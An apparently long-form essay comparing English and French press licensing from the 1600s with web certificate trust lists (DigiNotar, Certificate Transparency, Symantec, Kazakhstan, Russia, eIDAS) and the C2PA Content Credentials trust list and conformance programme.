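Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor of the Press in 1663, blamed the Company. He complained that the law trusted stationers to search for their own books and "to Punish Themselves". His criticism was fair, since a warden might well prefer selling a popular illegal pamphlet to seizing it. But L'Estrange also had a commercial interest, because the Crown gave him the exclusive right to publish news in return for his work as a licenser and investigator.

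L'Estrange could be effective when he knew where to look. In October 1663 he raided the house of the printer John Twyn before dawn and found sheets of a pamphlet that justified rebellion against the King. Twyn would not name the author, and a court convicted him of treason on evidence from the search and sentenced him to death.

The Crown later tried to control the Stationers' Company directly. The Company recounts that Charles II reissued its charter, giving the Crown power over the appointment of senior officials, and that William and Mary restored the original terms after the revolution of 1688.

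### What the Company did for readers

Adrian Johns gives a more favourable account of the Company in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He argues that early modern readers had little reason to trust a book merely because it was printed. It might be pirated, abridged without permission or falsely attributed to a famous author. In his view, print became reliable because particular people policed one another's conduct and built reputations.

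The Company did much of that work in London. Its Register recorded who had claimed a title, so a second publisher could not easily pass off his version as the original. Its court settled disputes between members who had to go on dealing with one another, and its officers could inspect workshops. A reader who knew which bookseller was responsible for a book could judge the risk of trusting it better than a reader with an anonymous sheet. Johns also describes how the Royal Society, the scientific body founded in 1660, used its own register and right to license books to protect its members' claims.

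Johns argues persuasively that some record of responsibility was needed, but his argument does less to justify the monopoly. The Register recorded who owned a title, not whether the text was accurate. The Company's court protected its members, and authors had no standing there as owners when a member mangled their work. Some of the worst editions came from the monopolists, as scholars complained later in the century.

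### Milton against licensing

John Milton published *Areopagitica*, the best-known English attack on licensing, in November 1644. According to Bridwell Library's *Milton, Areopagitica*, church authorities had made sure that his essay in favour of divorce was refused a licence. He published *Areopagitica* without a licence too, and its title page named Milton but not the printer.

In *Areopagitica*, Milton first traces licensing to the Catholic Inquisition, hoping to embarrass a Protestant Parliament. He then argues that people become good by meeting error and rejecting it, so removing bad books also removes the chance to choose well. Next he says the licensing order cannot work, because royalist newsbooks reached London every week despite it and false doctrine could spread by word of mouth. Finally, he says licensing harms learning. Anyone wise enough to judge books would hate the job, so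 it would fall to ignorant or corrupt men, and an author would have to return to them whenever he wanted to add a sentence.

Milton also imagines a reader who sees the licence in a book and asks who will vouch for the licenser's judgment. The bookseller answers that the state will, and the reader replies that the state can be as wrong about a licenser as a licenser can be about an author. Milton thinks a man who believes a doctrine only because his pastor says so is a kind of heretic, even if the doctrine is true. This is close to the modern objection to preemption, the idea that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons.

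Milton's strongest argument was the practical one, since Parliament had just conceded that its earlier orders had failed. His confidence that truth would win an open contest is harder to defend. In *Areopagitica* he writes that truth needs no "licensings to make her victorious". Yet when controls collapsed in 1641, London's printers sold invented atrocity stories about the rebellion in Ireland. Licensing might not have stopped these stories, because licensers looked for offence to Church and state and had no duty to check facts.

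Milton's idea of liberty also had limits. He would not tolerate Catholicism, and he accepted that the state could burn harmful books and punish the people responsible. In 1651 he became the licenser of a government newsbook. Although he opposed compulsory permission to print, he supported compulsory provenance, approving of an earlier parliamentary order that every book carry the names of its author and printer, or at least the printer's.

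Parliament kept licensing in spite of him. Half a century later, its critics had more success with arguments about the book trade.

### Locke and the vote of 1695

Parliament renewed the 1662 Act several times, let it lapse in 1679, revived it in 1685 and renewed it again in 1693. In 1694, as the next renewal decision approached, the philosopher John Locke wrote a memorandum against the Act for friends in Parliament, chiefly the MP Edward Clarke. He complained that its terms were so vague that rulers could ban whatever they disliked, including the discovery that the Earth moves. He argued that a man should be free to print whatever he could lawfully say, and answer for it afterwards. He thought gagging everyone in case somebody talked sedition made no more sense than tying everyone's hands in case somebody turned violent.

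Locke directed more of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". It had a monopoly on classical authors and sold bad editions at high prices, while Dutch booksellers, who faced open competition, sold theirs for less. He found it absurd that anyone should own the works of writers who had died before printing reached Europe. He suggested that rights bought from living authors should end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the book's first printing.

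Locke wanted to replace licensing with a rule that every book carry the name of its printer or bookseller, who would be legally responsible for the contents unless he could produce the person who had supplied them. This would have ended prior approval, but it would have exposed anonymous authors, because a bookseller facing prosecution could avoid punishment by naming them. Locke himself would have been at risk, since he published his *Two Treatises of Government* anonymously and acknowledged it only in his will.

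*Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) describes the Act's last months. A Commons committee recommended renewal in January 1695, but the House refused on 11 February. The Lords then put the Act back into a bill that renewed several expiring laws. On 17 April Clarke presented the Commons' reasons for refusing, and the Lords gave way the next day. The Act expired in May.

British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* lists eighteen reasons, twelve of which concern property in books, imports or restrictions on working people. For example, the Company could enter other people's books as its own, and imported books could rot on the dockside while customs officers waited for the bishops' scholar. An officer was not supposed to open a package of books without witnesses, but he could not know it held books until he opened it. A smith could be fined for making ironwork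 for a press even if he did not know what it was for.

A few of the Commons' reasons did concern the abuse of power. The Commons objected to house searches and excessive penalties, and noted that the Act neither limited the licenser's fee nor defined an "offensive" book. If the Catholic James II had still been king, they said, books against Catholicism would have counted as offensive. But none of the eighteen reasons was that prior approval is wrong in itself.

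Many historians treat the end of licensing as almost an accident. Robertson (2020) disagrees in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*. He points to Locke's influence on the MPs who led the opposition and argues that high prices were themselves an issue of liberty, because people cannot freely read books they cannot afford. Robertson shows that principle mattered to some of those involved, but it probably did not move the House as a whole. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the Commons had also appointed a committee to draft a new bill to control the press. Complaints about monopoly could win over members who still wanted censorship. The Commons also had a constitutional objection. Clarke told Locke that it would not let the Lords introduce a measure that imposed fines.

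### After the licence

Later attempts to restore licensing failed. Printers set up outside London, and the number of newspapers grew quickly. The first successful English daily, the *Daily Courant*, appeared in 1702. Kazan reports in a student thesis that newspaper sales reached 44,000 copies a week after the Act lapsed. Books that challenged Church doctrine also appeared, among them Locke's *The Reasonableness of Christianity* and John Toland's *Christianity Not Mysterious*.

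The government could still punish people after publication. Seditious libel, the crime of publishing something that brought the government into contempt, became the main charge it used. In 1703 Daniel Defoe stood in the pillory for a satirical pamphlet about religious dissenters. Secretaries of State went on issuing general search warrants until the courts ruled against these warrants in the 1760s. From 1712 a stamp duty of a halfpenny or a penny on each newspaper, plus a shilling on every advertisement, drove several papers out of business. The duty raised the price of all newspapers, whatever they printed, and hurt cheap ones most.

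After losing its protection, the Stationers' Company asked Parliament for a new law. The copyright statute of 1710 gave it only part of what it wanted. The law allowed authors as well as publishers to own the right to print, but limited that right to 21 years for existing books and 14 years for new ones, with another 14 if the author was still alive. An owner still had to register a title at Stationers' Hall before he could claim the statute's penalties, but the Company could not block him. If its clerk refused to register the title, the owner could publish a notice in the official *Gazette* with the same effect.

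### Tacit permissions in France

France kept prior censorship until the Revolution, but its officials found a way to let books through without endorsing them. A fully authorised book carried a censor's written approval and a royal privilege, which made the King appear to endorse it. The office in charge of the book trade gave tacit permission to works that seemed too bold for a royal privilege but too harmless or profitable to ban. A censor read the manuscript and officials recorded the decision, but the book came out without the privilege. It often claimed a foreign place of publication, such as London or Amsterdam.

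Chrétien-Guillaume de Lamoignon de Malesherbes, who ran the office from 1750 to 1763, used these permissions widely. He thought anyone who read only openly approved books would be almost a century behind the times. He also knew a refusal would send the business to Dutch and Swiss printers. After the government revoked the privilege of the *Encyclopédie*, the reference work edited by Denis Diderot, officials knowingly let its last ten volumes of text appear in 1765 under a false Neuchâtel imprint.

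Tacit permission made censorship milder, but it left authors and booksellers dependent on an official's continued goodwill. It also made the public record of where books came from unreliable. Informed readers learned that a book with "London" on its title page might have come from Paris, with the government's knowledge.

### The conditions of control

English licensing controlled printing because printers could not lawfully opt out. The Register had begun as a service to the trade and could have recorded ownership just as well if it had stayed voluntary. Once the law required an entry and a licence for nearly every book, denying either one could stop publication. Current laws that require marks on AI-made content restore some of that compulsion, but they generally do not require prior approval.

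Presses were also scarce. Twenty master printers had two or three presses each, perhaps fifty in total, and the bishops and the Company could know every printer by name. Limits on type-founders and the duty to report a new press kept the equipment traceable. Control broke down in the early 1640s, when there were too many small presses to find.

Several officials could license a book, but almost every London book also had to be entered in the same Register, kept by people who might be the applicant's competitors. Foreign presses were the main way around the Register, which is why the rules on imports were so strict.

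Finally, the law punished the absence of a licence. If a printer had no licence for a book, an officer could take him and the sheets before a magistrate without showing that the book was false or seditious. After licensing ended in 1695, the government had to identify particular words to prosecute.

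## Website certificates and the companies that decide which to trust, 1995 to 2026

A website certificate ties a public key to a web address so that a browser can set up an encrypted connection to the right site. In the mid-1990s certificates were optional, and mainly online shops bought them. Browser makers have since made them nearly compulsory, without any law requiring it. Chrome has labelled unencrypted sites "Not secure" since 2018, and in October 2025 Google announced that Chrome would start asking users for permission before opening any public site without encryption.

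C2PA uses the same type of certificate for cameras and editing software as the web uses for sites, so the web's thirty years of experience are the closest available evidence of how private trust lists work and who gains power from them.

### What the padlock meant

When a customer opens her bank's website, the site sends her browser a certificate containing its address, its public key and the signature of a certificate authority. The browser checks that the address matches, that the certificate is in date and that the signature leads back to an authority on its trust list. The site then proves that it holds the matching secret key, and the site and browser agree on a shared key for encrypting everything they send. For many years browsers showed a padlock when these steps succeeded.

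Before issuing the certificate, the authority should have checked that the applicant controlled the address, for instance by asking the applicant to put a particular file on the site. But any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any site. If one of them issues a false certificate for the bank, a criminal or government that controls part of the network can pose as the bank, read what the customer types and pass it on to the real site. Her browser will show no warning. Choosing an excellent authority for its own certificate does not protect the bank from a false one issued by another authority on the list.

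Four organisations keep the lists that matter most: Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Each accepts certificates from dozens of authorities.

A fraudster who registers a misspelled version of a bank's address can get a valid certificate for it, so the browser's padlock never meant that a site was honest. When Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral icon in 2023, it reported that only 11 percent of participants in its own study had correctly understood what the padlock meant.

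### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration among Dutch notaries. By 2011, browsers worldwide accepted its certificates, and the Dutch government used them for its own services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), written for the Dutch interior ministry, reconstructs how the company collapsed in the summer of 2011.

An intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached its certificate servers two weeks later by tunnelling through other machines. The first false certificate dates from 10 July, and investigators eventually identified 531. They could not rule out more, because the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs stored on them.

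DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July, after its staff repaired a routine test that compared the certificates with office records. It revoked the false certificates it found. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed a false certificate that covered every address ending in google.com.

Somebody used that certificate to pose as Google to people in Iran. On 28 August a Gmail user there posted on a Google help forum about a warning he saw in Chrome. In addition to the normal checks, Chrome checked Google's own sites against a built-in record of which certificates to expect. A browser without that record would have accepted the connection.

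The investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses that had received the false certificate, 95 percent of them in Iran. This only roughly indicates the number of people affected, because several can share an address and some old browsers were not counted. The investigators could count the addresses because browsers had checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. Such checks also routinely showed DigiNotar which addresses were visiting its customers' sites. Let's Encrypt, now the largest certificate authority, stopped responding to these checks in August 2025, partly to protect privacy. Firefox instead downloads a compressed list of revoked certificates, which weakens C2PA's argument that full lists are too large to distribute.

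On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted the company stopped. A court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. Its legitimate customers lost their certificates too, because nobody could reliably tell genuine certificates from false ones. The Dutch tax administration, however, depended so heavily on some DigiNotar certificates that it kept using them, with extra precautions, after the bankruptcy.

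### Certificate Transparency

The false Google certificate was discovered because one user saw a warning and mentioned it in public. Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, so that finding false certificates would depend less on luck.

Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft of it to several public logs run by different organisations. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the entry, usually within 24 hours. The authority puts these timestamps into the finished certificate. Chrome and Safari have required them on new certificates since 2018 and Firefox since 2025. If someone steals an authority's key and makes a false certificate, these browsers will therefore reject it unless it has been submitted to the logs. The owner of a web address can monitor the logs and investigate any certificate she did not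 request.

The logs are append-only, meaning an operator can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without leaving evidence. A hash tree makes this possible. The operator hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing step until a single hash remains. This last hash, called the root, depends on every entry in the log. The operator signs and publishes it.

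Take a log with eight certificates, whose hashes are H1 to H8. H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined together, H1234 is the hash of H12 and H34, and so on up to the root. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The checker then does the following:

1. She hashes the certificate herself to get H3.
2. She combines H3 with H4 to get H34.
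3. She combines H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. She combines H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the signed root.

If the two match, the certificate is in the log, because nobody knows how to find a different certificate that would lead to the same root. The checker does not need to see the other seven. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. A log with a billion entries needs about thirty, which take up less than a kilobyte at 32 bytes each.

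A similar proof shows that the operator has not changed earlier entries. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. The operator supplies H1234, H56 and H78. Combining the first two should give yesterday's root. Combining H56 with H78, and then H1234 with the result, should give today's root. If the operator had altered any of the first six entries, no set of hashes could pass both tests.

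These proofs have limits. A dishonest operator could show one version of the log to a victim and another to everyone else, so observers need to compare the roots they have received. Browsers mostly rely on the signed timestamps instead of requesting a proof at every visit, partly because the request would tell the operator which site somebody was opening. Logging a false certificate also doesn't stop it from working. Someone has to notice it and act, and many small organisations never check the logs.

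The logs also cover only certificates from authorities that browsers trust by default. Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* that the logs offer no protection when a government persuades people to install its own root certificate on their devices. The logs don't record refusals either, so they would not show that a newspaper had been denied a certificate by every authority.

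### The removal of Symantec and Entrust

In the early years, certificate issuers had more power than browser makers. VeriSign, founded in 1995, sold so many certificates that a browser that refused them could not have opened much of the commercial web. Symantec later bought that business. In January 2015, Symantec's brands accounted for more than 30 percent of valid certificates, according to Google's March 2017 proposal to withdraw trust from them.

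Google had already caught Symantec once through public logs, in September 2015, when it found a certificate for its own web address that Symantec staff had made for testing without Google's permission. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

A second investigation began in January 2017, after a post on a public Mozilla forum questioned some of Symantec's certificates. Symantec first reported 127 faulty certificates, but the number grew to at least 30,000 as Google kept asking questions. These were certificates that Symantec had failed to validate properly, not attacks. The Hacker News (2017) reported that Symantec called the 30,000 figure exaggerated. Google also found that Symantec had let at least four outside organisations have certificates issued without proper supervision.

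Removing an issuer as large as Symantec overnight would have broken a great many websites. Google also worried that a flood of errors would teach people to ignore security warnings, and that users would blame the browser if only one browser showed the errors. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) therefore set out a removal in two stages. Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 in April 2018, and almost all the rest in October 2018. By the time Google announced the final plan, less than eight months after the forum post, Symantec had agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the removal as a consensus among browser makers.

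In the discussion of Google's proposal, one site owner complained that "innocent bystanders" would suffer for Symantec's conduct. He had already lost his certificates when browsers stopped trusting StartCom, a much cheaper issuer. Another participant replied that trust in an authority is all or nothing, and that customers should blame Symantec. That reasoning is sound on security grounds, but the decision still harms customers who did nothing wrong and had no say in it.

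In June 2024 Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve rather than a break-in. Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. In September Google postponed its cut-off date to 11 November, and Apple and Mozilla set theirs for later in November. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another issuer, Sectigo, in 2025.

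Customers suffered much less this time. Certificates issued before the deadline kept working until they expired. Chrome enforced the deadline using timestamps from the public logs, so Entrust could not have evaded it by backdating certificates. Companies could also override the ban on their own computers.

Google keeps a certificate authority on its list only if the authority's value to Chrome users "exceeds the risk" of keeping it, a standard that leaves Google a great deal of discretion. Entrust's incident reports were public, so outsiders could judge Google's reasons for distrusting it, but no independent body heard an appeal. Google has also run its own certificate authority since 2017, so it decides whether its competitors can stay in business. Nothing in the Symantec or Entrust case suggests that Google acted to win customers, and other browser makers reached similar conclusions. The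 conflict of interest would matter more if Google ever acted alone.

The industry's rule-making shows the same shift in power. Issuers and browser makers set common standards through the CA/Browser Forum. In 2019 the issuers voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from about 27 months to 13. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would reject longer certificates anyway, and the issuers had to comply. When the Forum voted on much deeper cuts in 2025, no issuer opposed them. According to the hosting company Bacloud's *SSL/TLS Certificate Lifespans Are Changing in 2026* (2026), the limit fell to about 200 days in 2026 and will fall to about 100 in 2027. The final cut, to 47 days, is due in 2029.

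### Free certificates from Let's Encrypt

For a long time, the price of certificates kept many small sites from using encryption. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority founded with help from Mozilla and the digital-rights group EFF, began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015. A website's software requests a certificate, completes a small task set by Let's Encrypt that only the controller of the address could do, and receives the certificate within seconds. Applicants do not need to give a name or a payment card, which may matter as much to a dissident blogger as the price.

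By 2020, between 74 and 95 percent of daily web traffic used encryption, according to figures that Sundara Raman and colleagues cite. Let's Encrypt deserves much of the credit, but browser makers also pressed site owners to switch.

Cheap certificates led to concentration among issuers. In a talk in *Соединение защищено*, Смышляев, a director of the Russian cryptography firm CryptoPro, lists the five largest issuers for .ru addresses in 2023. Let's Encrypt had issued 960,000 certificates, about 75 percent of the five issuers' total, and Cloudflare was second with 110,000. Worldwide, surveys of websites in 2025 generally put Let's Encrypt's share above half, and TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data up to September 2026, still ranks it first. Counts of certificates issued exaggerate its lead somewhat, because its certificates last at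 most 90 days and each renewal counts as a new one.

A site that Let's Encrypt turns away can usually get a certificate from another authority. Other authorities, some of them also free, support the same open standard for requesting certificates, so switching may take only a change of settings. A long failure at Let's Encrypt would be harder to handle, since hundreds of millions of sites might look for a new issuer in the same few weeks. Shorter certificate lifetimes make that risk worse. They also strengthen every issuer's power to refuse, because once certificates last 47 days, a site whose issuer declines to renew will have to find another within seven weeks.

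### Kazakhstan's interception certificate

Kazakhstan's government openly tried to read encrypted traffic. In November 2015 it changed the law to require internet providers to use a "national security certificate" on foreign traffic. It also asked Mozilla to add a state authority to Firefox's list of trusted authorities. Mozilla refused because the audit reports were incomplete and it feared that the government would use the certificate for interception. After several organisations sued, the government dropped the plan.

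On 17 July 2019, Kazakhstan tried again to get its government certificate trusted, this time without asking the companies that keep the lists of trusted certificates. Internet providers sent customers text messages telling them to install the certificate on every device. The certificate let the government impersonate any website to anyone who installed it.

Sundara Raman and colleagues measured the system from inside and outside the country and found that it targeted 37 of the 10,000 most popular web addresses. Twenty belonged to Google and seven to Facebook, which suggests that the system's purpose was surveillance and not, as officials said, protection from cyberattacks. It affected 7 to 24 percent of the servers the researchers tested, depending on where they tested from, and ran on and off for 21 days. People who had not installed the certificate could not open most of the targeted sites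 while interception was active.

Browsers normally accept certificates that users install themselves, because companies and software developers have legitimate reasons to inspect their own traffic. In August 2019, however, Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the Kazakhstan government's certificate even for people who had installed it. Whalley (2019), writing for Google, argued that support for user-installed certificates was not appropriate for intercepting traffic on the public internet. According to EFF, the government had already switched off the interception system and called it a successful pilot that it might repeat.

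It did so in December 2020 with a new certificate. *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan* (Erwin and Wilson, 2020) announced that Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft would block it too.

Interception continued after the block. *Kazakhstan*, a study by the internet censorship monitor OONI, found false certificates from four state authorities in data from 2021 to 2024. The certificates targeted at least 14 addresses, including several news sites and Pinterest, on at least 19 networks. Mozilla had blocked all four authorities, so Firefox would have rejected the certificates and shown an error, and the government would not have seen the user's messages.

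The government could still stop her from reaching the site. OONI found that at least 17 news sites and 73 sites offering anti-censorship tools were blocked in Kazakhstan in the year to June 2024, mostly by internet providers cutting the connection before encryption started. The browser makers protected the privacy of people there fairly well, but no trust list can prevent this kind of blocking, so they could do little about access to news.

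### Russia's state certificate authority

The companies that decide which certificates to trust refused to cooperate with Kazakhstan's government when it wanted to spy. In Russia, certificate authorities stopped serving organisations under sanctions, and the state began issuing certificates in their place.

According to Смышляев, issuers revoked the certificates of Russia's central bank, its defence ministry and large banks such as Sberbank and VTB after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Several issuers stopped serving Russian sites altogether. In March, Russia's digital ministry set up its own certificate authority. Yandex Browser and another Russian browser accepted it, but the main international browsers did not.

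EFF acknowledged in 2022 that Russians might need the new certificates to reach government services and sanctioned sites, but warned that the arrangement "also enables spying on Russians, now and in the future". A browser that trusts the state authority will accept its certificate for a foreign email service as well as for a Russian bank. Russia publishes the names of sites that receive these certificates, according to Yandex's *How to check for SSL/TLS site certificates*. But the list is on the government's services portal, so the public has to trust the government to list everything.

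For a few years many Russian organisations avoided the state authority. The country's leading registrar, RU-CENTER, advised customers in sanctioned sectors to buy certificates from GlobalSign, which belongs to a Japanese group but is registered in Belgium. In June 2026 GlobalSign began revoking the certificates of companies under EU sanctions, as ServerNews reported in *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у российских компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026). Let's Encrypt had already stopped serving sanctioned organisations.

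Early reports said that 15,000 to 20,000 domains were at risk. The first confirmed cases covered more than 300 domains belonging to 44 companies, including Gazprombank and the oil company Rosneft, according to Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026). By July some Russian sites no longer opened properly in Chrome, Safari or Edge, and the ministry was urging everyone to install the state certificate. In November Коммерсантъ's *У российских сайтов вновь начали отзывать сертификаты безопасности* (2026) reported that dozens more organisations on EU and US sanctions lists might lose their certificates.

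The revocations show that a government can use a private issuer to make a website fail for visitors anywhere, and that all the issuers subject to the same law may have to act alike. Sanctions on a state oil company are not censorship in the ordinary sense, since GlobalSign acted on who its customers were, not on what they published. The revocations also gave ordinary Russians a practical reason to install a certificate that makes them easier to spy on.

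Browser makers face a harder choice with Russia's certificate than with Kazakhstan's, which had no comparable legitimate use. The ministry's advice implies that foreign browsers still accept the Russian certificate once a user has installed it. Blocking it would remove a surveillance risk but also cut people off from their banks' websites.

### Article 45 of the eIDAS regulation

The European Union has used legislation to challenge the companies that decide which certificates to trust. Its 2014 eIDAS regulation on electronic identification and signatures also created "qualified" website certificates, which name the legal person behind a site. National supervisors approve the authorities that issue them, but browsers did not have to accept these authorities, and the certificates had little practical effect. In June 2021 the European Commission proposed an amendment to Article 45 that would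 require browsers to recognise the certificates and display the owner's name.

The Commission argued that people have a right to know who runs a website, especially before they pay or hand over personal data. European law already required certificate issuers to undergo audits and public supervision. The Commission objected that a few mostly American companies could make a supervisor's approval worthless by leaving an issuer off their lists of trusted issuers. Unlike a browser maker, a national supervisor answers to courts and an elected government.

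Mozilla and other critics replied that the proposal would let any of the 27 member states place an authority in every browser, and that browser makers could not promptly remove one that went wrong. They also feared that the law would prevent browser makers from imposing further security rules, such as requiring the use of public logs. More than 500 researchers signed an open letter in November 2023 warning that governments could use the system to intercept traffic. The Commission denied that it intended this or that the law permitted it.

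DigiNotar's history supports the critics' argument about speed. The Dutch telecoms regulator, which had registered the company as an issuer of qualified signatures, ended that registration on 14 September 2011, eleven days after most of the remaining browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar. If browser makers had been required to wait for the regulator, users would have been exposed for longer.

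The browser makers also doubted that displaying names would help. Several browsers had shown the owner's company name beside the address for years, but they moved it out of sight in 2019 because few users noticed or understood it. A supervisor's confirmation that a company exists also doesn't prevent another company from sharing its name. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll legally registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a certificate that made browsers show the same name as the well-known payments company.

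The amended regulation has been in force since 20 May 2024. Browsers must recognise qualified certificates and show the identity data in a user-friendly way, and nobody may add compulsory requirements for the certificates beyond those in the regulation. But a recital, the explanatory part of the law, says that browser makers remain free to protect web addresses and encrypted traffic as they think best. The European standards body ETSI has specified a way to separate encryption from identification. A site can use an ordinary certificate from the browser's own list for encryption and attach a qualified certificate that supplies only the name.

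A browser maker may also act against a qualified certificate if it has "substantiated concerns" about a breach. It must then notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the issuer and the certificate's owner in writing. The supervisor investigates, and if it lets the issuer keep its status, it asks the browser maker to lift the restriction.

Few private trust lists face outside review like this, and it is a real improvement for an issuer that a browser maker has wrongly dropped. The review is less reassuring when the supervisor's own government wants the issuer's certificate for surveillance. The law will face its hardest test if a browser maker and a national supervisor disagree about whether such an issuer is safe.

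### Which safeguards worked

Certificate Transparency worked because it was combined with a credible threat of removal from browsers' trusted lists. The logs produced evidence that Symantec could not explain away, and the browser makers could use that evidence to destroy its certificate business. Without the threat, an authority could have apologised for each mistake and carried on. The logs also let outsiders check the browser makers' accusations rather than take them on trust.

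The threat of removal was credible partly because Entrust's customers could buy a certificate from another issuer the same day, so Google could punish Entrust without cutting off their websites. If a trust list had only a few issuers, its keeper would be more reluctant to remove a bad one, and each removal would do more harm to the people who relied on that issuer.

Having four competing list keepers protects readers from one careless company much better than it protects a publisher from one hostile company. Mozilla debated its decisions in public, while Google noted in 2017 that Apple and Microsoft did not announce changes in advance, so an outsider could compare one company's reasoning with another's behaviour. But a commercial website needs to work in every major browser, so the strictest list keeper effectively sets the rule for everyone.

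None of these safeguards lets a website contest an issuer's refusal to give it a certificate. This has been manageable because refusals were rare and another issuer was usually available. The main exception so far is the sanctioned Russian companies. Their alternative was an authority run by the Russian state, which visitors to their websites also had to trust.

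## The C2PA trust list, 2021 to 2026

The C2PA coalition writes the standard for Content Credentials, sets the rules for signers and keeps the list of certificate authorities that programs checking the credentials must accept. It uses the same kind of certificates as the web, where four competing organizations keep such lists. A camera maker or app developer that C2PA turns down cannot go to another list keeper with comparable reach.

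### Founders, seats and votes

Six organisations made up C2PA's first steering committee in 2021: Adobe, the chip companies Arm and Intel, the BBC, Microsoft, and Truepic, which makes software for verifying photographs. They set up the coalition under the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that gives standards projects a legal structure and ready-made agreements.

Under C2PA's early charter, each steering member had one vote on the committee, however many of its staff took part. The committee was to seek consensus first. If that failed, a decision needed the votes of at least three quarters of the members that had attended at least two of the last four meetings. With all six founders active, that meant five votes, so any two of them could block a decision.

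The committee also decides who may join. General members can vote on drafts in working groups, where contributors can take part but not vote. Only the steering committee can approve a finished specification. Steering and general members pay a sponsorship fee and must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Three quarters of the committee can expel a member, and the charter does not require them to give a reason. Members need permission to disclose the coalition's discussions publicly.

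Members have equal votes, so Microsoft cannot outvote the BBC, but most seats belong to companies whose own products need approval or whose apps show the results to readers. Amazon and Meta have joined the committee since it began, according to C2PA. Nottingham warns that companies may capture the body that oversees them. C2PA is an unusual case because companies it oversees also founded it.

### From self-signed pictures to an official list

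The first version of the C2PA standard, in December 2021, had no mandatory trust list. Developers of verification software could choose which certificate authorities to accept. The standard also let people sign with certificates they made themselves, so those who could not get one from an authority could still take part.

But a self-made certificate can carry any name. *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes how Neal Krawetz, a co-author of the Golaszewski study, forged a record that included the camera maker Leica's correct German address. Every checking tool reported the signature as correct. Only the Content Credentials reference site warned that the certificate came from an unknown source, because it compared certificates with a list. Krawetz pointed out that a forger could avoid that warning by buying a trusted certificate for $289.

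C2PA's checking site, Verify, used an interim trust list, which C2PA (2025) describes as "internally maintained & unofficial". Until the end of 2025, a developer could buy a certificate from any authority and ask C2PA to add it to the list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate* recommended email-signing certificates as usually the simplest and cheapest option.

Version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, released in January 2024, created an official trust list. It also limited signing of the main record to hardware and software, which could previously sign on behalf of a person or organisation. A newspaper's editing program, for example, now signs instead of the newspaper. A publisher that wants its name on a picture needs an optional add-on from a separate group. The add-on still depends on C2PA's list, because the record that contains it needs a C2PA certificate.

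The official list had little backing until June 2025, when C2PA opened its conformance programme, which approves products and certificate authorities. ToIP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) summarises a talk by Scott Perry, who helped design the programme. He said that C2PA had published a specification but could not control how people used it. The programme gave it that control through legal agreements and public lists. Since July 2025, C2PA's certificates have also had their own type, which nobody can use for email or other purposes.

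### How a product gets approved

Suppose a small company in Nairobi has written a camera app for human-rights monitors and wants verification software to show its pictures as Trusted. *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025) describes five steps for joining the trust list: an expression of interest, a legal agreement, an intake form, an assessment and an update to the public list.

The company fills in a short form on C2PA's website and signs the agreement. It then describes its organisation, its product and the systems the product relies on. It must also explain how the app creates and stores its secret keys and what would stop someone from misusing them. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the company must support this with diagrams and documents, and C2PA's staff work through any questions with it.

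The programme began with self-assertion, in which applicants vouch for their own compliance. In May 2025 Perry said this was because "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". By November he and Scouten were planning independent checks for the second quarter of 2026, though they put a question mark beside the date. The Content Authenticity Initiative's August 2026 description of the programme still mentions no outside auditor.

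Self-assertion helps the company in Nairobi, which might not be able to afford an audit. It also helps careless or dishonest applicants, and a reader who sees the word "Trusted" will probably assume that the product has been independently tested. When C2PA introduces audits, it will have to choose between the interests of small developers and those of readers, unless it subsidises the developers' audits.

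The assessment also gives the product a maximum assurance level. Level 1 has more flexible requirements. Level 2 requires the keys to be kept in protected hardware and the device to provide evidence that it is in a secure state. Each certificate records a level, which can be lower than the product's maximum if a particular phone is less secure. Perry and Scouten expected four levels eventually, but in August 2026 there were still two.

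If the assessment succeeds, C2PA adds the app to its public list of conforming products and issues a conformance letter. The company takes the letter to a certificate authority on the trust list. One of these authorities, SSL.com, describes its process in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*. It checks that the company is legally registered, is operating and has an authorised contact, then confirms which product will use the certificate before issuing it.

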